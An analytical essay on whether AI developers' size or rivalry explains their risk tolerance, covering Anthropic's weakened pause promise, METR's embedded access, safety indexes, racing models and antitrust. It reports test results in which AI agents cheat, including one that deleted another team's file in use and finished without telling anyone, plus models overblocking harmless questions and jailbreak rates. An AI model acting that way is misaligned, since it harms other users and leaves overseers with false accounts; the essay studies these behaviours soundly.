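In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, which is the best evidence that it stayed cautious after weakening its promise. The Future of Life Institute notes that the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws and could write working attacks for less than $50 per run. Anthropic could presumably have sold it to far more customers, at a time when its sales were growing very quickly.

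Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction. On 2 April, five days before announcing the restriction, Anthropic had amended the policy to make clear that it could pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Critics of the February rewrite can reasonably answer that a company never needed permission to be careful. The old promise was valuable because it was supposed to apply even when managers would rather go ahead.

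Anthropic gave up more by withholding Mythos than by withholding the first Claude, because it now had customers and close rivals. The Mythos decision is therefore stronger evidence of a low risk tolerance. But the danger was also far easier to demonstrate in 2026, and a cyberattack using an Anthropic model would have damaged a much more valuable company. A shortage of computing capacity may also have made a narrow release more attractive.

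Anthropic accepted more risk in June, when it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it knew were imperfect. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. The suspension is evidence of the government's risk tolerance rather than Anthropic's, since the company had already decided to release the model.

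### METR's access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started. Anthropic gave six METR staff members laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports and does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

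METR had already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

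A larger study published the same day, 5 November, shows how much depends on what Anthropic lets METR publish. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

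The result matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly a main cause, as a sign that its models have become highly capable. Outsiders can't judge how close Anthropic is to that doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still describe the missing evidence in general terms.

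British MPs then asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He made a good point that Anthropic's reason for withholding the material from competitors did not explain withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

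In September, before the arrangement began, SE Gyges (2026) had objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small, too socially close to AI companies, and dependent on access that Anthropic could withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, though its critical reviews suggest that these ties have not silenced it. METR's lack of power is the bigger problem. Anthropic compares METR's staff with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR can only publish its opinion, whereas a bank regulator can order a bank to change what it does.

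### Did growth make Anthropic less careful?

The public record mostly shows Anthropic strengthening the safeguards on its later models, the opposite of what one would expect if growth had made it more tolerant of risk. Opus 4 had stronger safeguards than earlier models, Mythos Preview was released only to a small group, and Fable 5 blocked so many harmless questions that it annoyed customers. But these models were also more dangerous, so the remaining risk may have stayed the same or even risen despite the better safeguards.

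As Anthropic grew, it had more to lose by keeping its promise to pause. A long pause would have lost it modest sales in 2023, but by 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion, it could have lost its place among the leading developers. That commercial pressure could explain why Anthropic weakened its open-ended promise even if its tolerance for risk had not changed, although a higher tolerance would explain it too.

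Anthropic's claim that the old policy was impracticable is only partly convincing. Specifying the right tests and safeguards years ahead was impracticable, and that justifies more flexible thresholds. But a company can always stop training a model. Anthropic could have kept its promise to stop and allowed the board and the trust to waive it, with a public explanation, if a reckless rival pulled ahead. Anthropic could still keep the promise, but had come to see its drawbacks as too great.

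The record since February best fits a company that relies less on pausing and more on safeguards, restricted access and outside scrutiny. These measures do not fully replace a pause. Classifiers protect the public from people who misuse a released model, but do little about a model that causes harm while the company is still developing it. A pause would at least stop that model from becoming more capable.

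The old promise may also have helped produce the safeguards. Anthropic had to have its ASL-3 protections ready by the time a model needed them, or else stop, which gave its engineers a deadline that executives could not easily ignore. Anthropic counts this kind of pressure among the old policy's successes and hopes that published safety goals will have the same effect. But it describes the goals as "not hard commitments", so missing one would cause some embarrassment but would not require it to hold back a model.

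A weaker promise can matter before any release becomes riskier. Anthropic's present managers may be as careful as before, but their successors will inherit fewer restrictions, and employees who object to a release will have a weaker commitment to cite. The original promise also gave rivals some assurance that Anthropic would stop if the danger became too great, which could have made it easier for them to stop as well.

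Someone could test whether the weaker promise has already led to a riskier release by applying the May 2025 policy to every model Anthropic has released since February 2026. The test would be imperfect because Anthropic never fully specified the safeguards for the highest levels. The July models are an obvious place to start, given METR's finding about them, and METR's staff are among the few outsiders with enough access to try.

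## Do size or rivals better explain how developers differ today?

OpenAI and Anthropic both grew while their rivals and models were also changing, so neither company's history can isolate the effect of size. Comparing several developers at about the same time partly avoids this problem, because they all sell in the same market. This comparison gives little evidence that bigger developers are more careful. Very large companies appear near both the top and the bottom of the available rankings, and Google's models differ from each other more than most companies differ from one another.

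### Two scorecards

The table covers five developers that appear in both the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index and Gray Swan's December cheating tests. The size figures mix revenue with market value, so they rank the developers only roughly.

| Developer | Ownership | Approximate size | Index grade | How often its models cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | About $400 billion of revenue in 2025 | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
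| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Worth about $1.7 trillion | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | Private, controlled by a foundation | Seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Z.ai | Chinese, listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Worth about $7 billion when it listed | D- | Between 16.6% and 44.1% |

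For the index, experts read evidence on 37 practices in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Each expert graded companies in the areas they knew about and could weight the practices as they chose. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

Companies score higher under this method if they publish more. The institute relied mostly on public documents, plus a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, and it acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. Information sharing also counts as much as risk assessment. Z.ai finished above xAI overall, although xAI did slightly better on risk assessment. A large company can more easily pay people to write policies and answer surveys, so large companies could score higher on the index even if they took the same risks as small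 ones.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives AI agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. One agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

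With only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between Anthropic's best models and Google's might therefore be partly luck, but the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be explained that way. The rates in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's. The report defines cheating differently, as leaving the permitted scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule, and it uses an automated monitor that may miss some cases.

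Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it ranks. It sells private tests to AI developers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, was chairing OpenAI's safety committee when the attorneys general set conditions for it in October 2025. These ties don't make OpenAI's first place wrong, and Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest and publishes its data. It would still help if someone unconnected with OpenAI repeated the result.

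Neither scorecard measures risk tolerance. One company might be willing to release a model that cheats in up to 10% of runs but have one that cheats in only 1%, while another might accept no more than 5% and have one that cheats in 4%. The first company would look safer despite tolerating more risk. A high rate might also mean that the company never ran a test like Gray Swan's, or that it expected customers to use the model only for simple jobs.

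### Is there a size pattern?

Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash have cheating rates 55 percentage points apart, a wider gap than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. Google's size, shareholders and brand are the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference.

Some of the difference is probably due to newer models. The Gemini 4 models had cheating rates from 8.0% to 19.5%, all far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's rate likewise fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Flash models are also Google's faster, cheaper ones, which may get less attention than its best models. But cheaper models don't always cheat more. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs less than Astra and did almost as well.

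Size doesn't explain the differences any better among models with published weights. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating. Nvidia is one of the world's most valuable companies and Z.ai is tiny by comparison, but models from both had cheating rates between 16.6% and 44.1%.

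The ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions planted in material an agent reads, the reverse of their position on cheating. Gray Swan's attackers got help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7% of attempts and from GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4%. A buyer could therefore accurately call Google's models safer or less safe than OpenAI's, depending on the hazard considered.

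Size seems to explain only part of the index's grades. The top three developers are all very large, and the three much smaller ones, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, got a D- and two Fs. But Meta, with about $200 billion of revenue in 2025, got a D+, Alibaba's cloud business got a D-, and xAI got an F. Perhaps only developers above a certain size can afford a broad testing programme, and not all of them want one.

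Grades have moved in different directions since the previous edition. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C while its valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion. Anthropic kept its C+ while growing even faster. Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F. Small changes mean little, because the institute added two practices and a new reviewer, but growth clearly didn't raise every developer's grade.

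### xAI before and after SpaceX

xAI is a useful test because it suddenly became part of a much larger company while Elon Musk stayed in charge. When he ran it as a separate startup, it took conspicuous risks. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI launched its next model a day later. Around the following New Year, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index nevertheless credited xAI with meaningful steps towards a safety framework, though one of limited scope.

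SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. A scandal at xAI could now hurt a business with rockets, satellites and government contracts, so a company that cared about its exposure should have become more careful. But by June, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could find no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but its framework did not link crossing one to a decision about release. For the first time, xAI also did not answer the institute's survey. Grok 4.7's cheating rate in December suggests that xAI has not improved much since.

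The June evidence came only four months after the takeover and before SpaceX listed, and the image scandal that counted against xAI happened before the takeover. A large company may need longer than that to change a new division. Still, there is no sign so far that a richer parent made xAI more cautious, perhaps because a chatbot's faults hardly threaten SpaceX's main business. Musk's own tolerance for risk seems a simpler explanation than company size, since it applies both before and after the takeover.

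### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot, a Chinese startup, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. Theories about small companies would not predict this precaution. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

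Moonshot may have wanted to reassure foreign customers or governments, or to do less harm. Fear of lawsuits is very unlikely to have been the reason, because a foreign hospital attacked with the model would struggle to collect damages from a startup in China.

The precaution was also modest, though it was more than Moonshot had to do. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was much better at hacking. It published the weights on 4 November, so other people could train the missing skills back in. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among models with published weights on a broad index of ability, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The precaution therefore seems to have had little effect on the model's overall performance.

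### Microsoft's draft rules

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that a model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. The second requirement addresses the weakness that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra later that month.

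Microsoft's size alone doesn't explain this caution, since the company was also very large when it hurried a chatbot into Bing to win users from Google. Its competitive position has changed more than its size since then. By 2026 it sold many AI products built on other companies' models, so it would lose fewer sales by releasing an overly cautious model than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

The code was also only a draft that Microsoft had not yet used in training, though it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. It is easy to write that a model must fail rather than break a rule, but much harder to sell a model that fails more often than a rival's. Keeping the rule after customers complain about unfinished work would be much better evidence of Microsoft's low risk tolerance than the draft is.

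### A race between two companies

Microsoft's change of position suggests that a company's place relative to its rivals may matter more than its size. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this idea, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
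2. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins the race.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.6, and enmity is 1. The leader wants to be careful and picks a safety level of 0.8, for a score of 0.1 (0.9 minus 0.8). The follower can beat that score with a safety level just under 0.5. It does so because an almost even chance of success is better than losing, which would give it nothing. The leader then has to lower its own safety level.

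The cuts stop when the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and its score rises to 0.6. The follower could match that score only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain and a win worthless to it. The leader wins the race, with a 70% chance of disaster.

If enmity is only 0.5, the follower benefits somewhat from the leader's success and gives up sooner. When the leader's safety level is 0.6, the follower expects 0.3 from losing (a 60% chance of an outcome worth half as much as its own success) and at most 0.3 from overtaking. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

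The result changes when nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. Suppose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and there are *n* teams. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s* to it. But it also takes *ε* more risk in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. These effects balance when

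*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*).

With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two companies choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five companies, it is 80%. If two companies know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a company that knows it is losing has a reason to gamble on catching up. By this reasoning, public rankings of which model is ahead could do some harm, though they also help customers and regulators.

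The model contains no term for a company's size. Multiplying everything a company can win or lose by ten leaves its choice unchanged, as in the rule for when waiting pays. But growth can enter indirectly:

- Capability. If the leader's extra money lifts its capability from 0.9 to 1.1, its lead grows to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 50%. If the follower grows instead, from 0.6 to 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.
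- Enmity. A company with other profitable businesses can live with losing. SpaceX could still launch rockets if Anthropic won.
- The number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which usually makes the race safer in their model and always makes the companies larger.

Whether growth is dangerous depends on which developer is growing. A large company can be careful when it is far ahead, but it may not feel able to be careful if a rival is close behind.

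Real competition is less extreme than in this theoretical model. Developers release many AI systems instead of a single decisive one, and the runner-up still has customers and can catch up within months, so developers have less reason to gamble on any one release. In the theoretical model, a disaster is also equally bad for everyone, whereas a cyberattack may cost its victims billions and the developer very little. That makes the model too optimistic, because companies that escape most of the harm would cut their precautions further.

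### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several developers' own policies take this race into account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the relative-risk clauses in force in October 2025. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks, at least six referred to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly.

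| Company | What its policy provided in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if it confirmed that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might lower security if public models with similar abilities had weaker security |
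| Meta | A model was critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to existing tools, including models with published weights |
| Amazon | It asked whether a model gave material help beyond public research and existing tools |

All six companies were large or extremely well funded, so growth had evidently not freed them from worrying about rivals. Most of the clauses were also new. Anthropic's original policy of 2023 had allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. It broadened the exception in October 2024, and the other five companies' clauses appeared between February and April 2025. (Anthropic later went further and made its commitment to pause depend on its rivals.)

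The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard does little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. A developer that blocks questions about hacking may only send hackers to another developer and give its honest customers a worse product. OpenAI's clause allows a change only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

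A company can't easily tell when those conditions hold. It would have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards, although rivals keep many safeguards secret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it wasn't even sure whether its own model had crossed a threshold. A company under pressure to compete is also likely to judge its own safeguards more favorably than everyone else's.

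Even a correct assessment may not be enough. Williams and colleagues point out that some criminals will not know about the weaker model or will find it hard to use, and that two models together may help criminals more than either alone. They add that it would be strange for an aviation company to ask for laxer safety rules because a competitor had killed more people.

For accidents, the argument fails most clearly when a large company copies a small one. Suppose a startup's chatbot has a million users and a fault that seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, or 10 people. If a company with 500 million users drops its protection against the same fault because the startup has none, its chatbot harms 5,000. The large company's product is no more dangerous per user than one already on the market, but total harm has risen about 500-fold.

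A different problem with Meta's wording is that two companies' models could each help someone cause a catastrophe and neither would count as critical, because the catastrophe would still be possible with the other model. Each company could correctly say that its model made no difference, even if someone had used it to cause the catastrophe.

### How small increases add up

A series of reasonable-looking adjustments can raise the total risk a lot. Suppose six developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 5.9%. If one developer drops some safeguards and its own risk rises to 2%, the total rises to 6.8%.

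The other five companies notice, and each relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 1.5%, still well below the reckless company's. Each decision adds only about half a percentage point to the total, which executives might sincerely call small. After all five, the total is 9.1%, more than 50% higher than at the start. If the reckless company then cuts its safeguards further to regain its advantage, the others can relax theirs again, this time starting from a higher total risk.

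Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster "race to the bottom", in which one company defects and the others cut their safeguards at about the same time. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival limits how far it can follow that rival in one step, but as the example shows, it doesn't prevent safeguards from weakening gradually.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about collective weakening, and adds that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing. This wording makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company followed its policy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found the same conditional attitude at every developer with a framework.

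The clauses may also affect companies that never meant to provoke a response from rivals. Under a rule like Microsoft's, Kimi K3.1 Pro becomes part of the baseline because anyone can download it. A later model with similar hacking ability would then seem to add little danger. By removing some of that ability, Moonshot therefore made its own model less dangerous and also slightly lowered the baseline risk that larger companies compare their models against.

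The risk of being sued could make large developers more reluctant than startups to use these clauses. A company that recognised a danger, protected people from it and then withdrew the protection would find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Precautions at only one mine would not have saved the worker, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. A trillion-dollar developer has more reason to worry about such a ruling than a startup that couldn't pay the damages.

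### Could developers agree to slow down together?

If each developer hurries because of the others, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down at once. OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits for this purpose. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these offers applied only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Nobody offered to stop first or defined what would start or end a pause.

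American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree privately not to sell a better product. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and such an agreement fairly obviously restrains trade. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so this risk also grows with a company's sales.

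In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The case looks weak unless the subscribers find private communications, since courts generally require more than similar behaviour to prove an agreement. Every company also refused to move first, which suggests that they had agreed on little.

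Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for some activities. Companies can already jointly ask the government for stricter rules, and American law treats registered joint research relatively leniently. They should usually be safe sharing test methods and incident reports if they leave out prices and launch plans. An agreement to hold back models above a certain capability is much harder to defend without government backing.

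There are good reasons for antitrust law to treat agreements between rivals with suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. AI developers with an antitrust exemption could likewise agree on a low safety standard, or on limits that stop smaller companies from catching up. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

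A private pause might also reduce safety. If the leader in the two-company race pauses until an outsider cuts its lead from 0.3 to 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.3 when the race resumes. A pause among the American leaders would have the same problem if Moonshot and other Chinese developers kept going. It could still be worthwhile if the leaders used the time to make precautions less burdensome, which the model doesn't allow for.

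The antitrust objection is therefore strong against a secret or purely private deal but fairly weak against limits set by governments. A legal limit would cover companies that refused to join a private deal, and no company would have to go first. A regulator could also check whether the limit was protecting the public or the incumbents. Antitrust law does not excuse going ahead with a release that a company thinks is too dangerous, since any developer may legally delay its own model.

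### How far can rivalry override size?

Suppose a serious failure would cost a developer half its value. With no close rival, delaying a release costs 0.1% of its value, so it should wait if that cuts the chance of failure by more than 0.2 percentage points. With a close rival, the delay costs 3% because customers who leave may never return, so waiting has to cut the chance of failure by more than 6 points. In this example, a close rival raises the threshold thirtyfold whether the company is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion.

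Size matters again if it changes those percentages, for instance because a larger developer has more products to fall back on. But a close rival can outweigh this effect, as it did when Google reversed course after ChatGPT's release.

Even intense rivalry doesn't always lead a company to release a risky model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic and Google were close competitors, presumably because it thought the model was likely to cause trouble soon after release. Competition most affects how companies treat dangers that are improbable or fall mostly on other people, because they expect to gain little by waiting.

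Rivalry better explains what the developers have in common than how they differ. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their promises to pause, and this fits, since they all faced the same competitors. But xAI faces those competitors too, and its newest model cheated about sixty times as often as OpenAI's. Being behind doesn't seem enough to explain xAI's haste, because Moonshot was also behind and removed some of its model's hacking ability. The priorities of the people in charge seem to explain such large differences better than either size or rivals.
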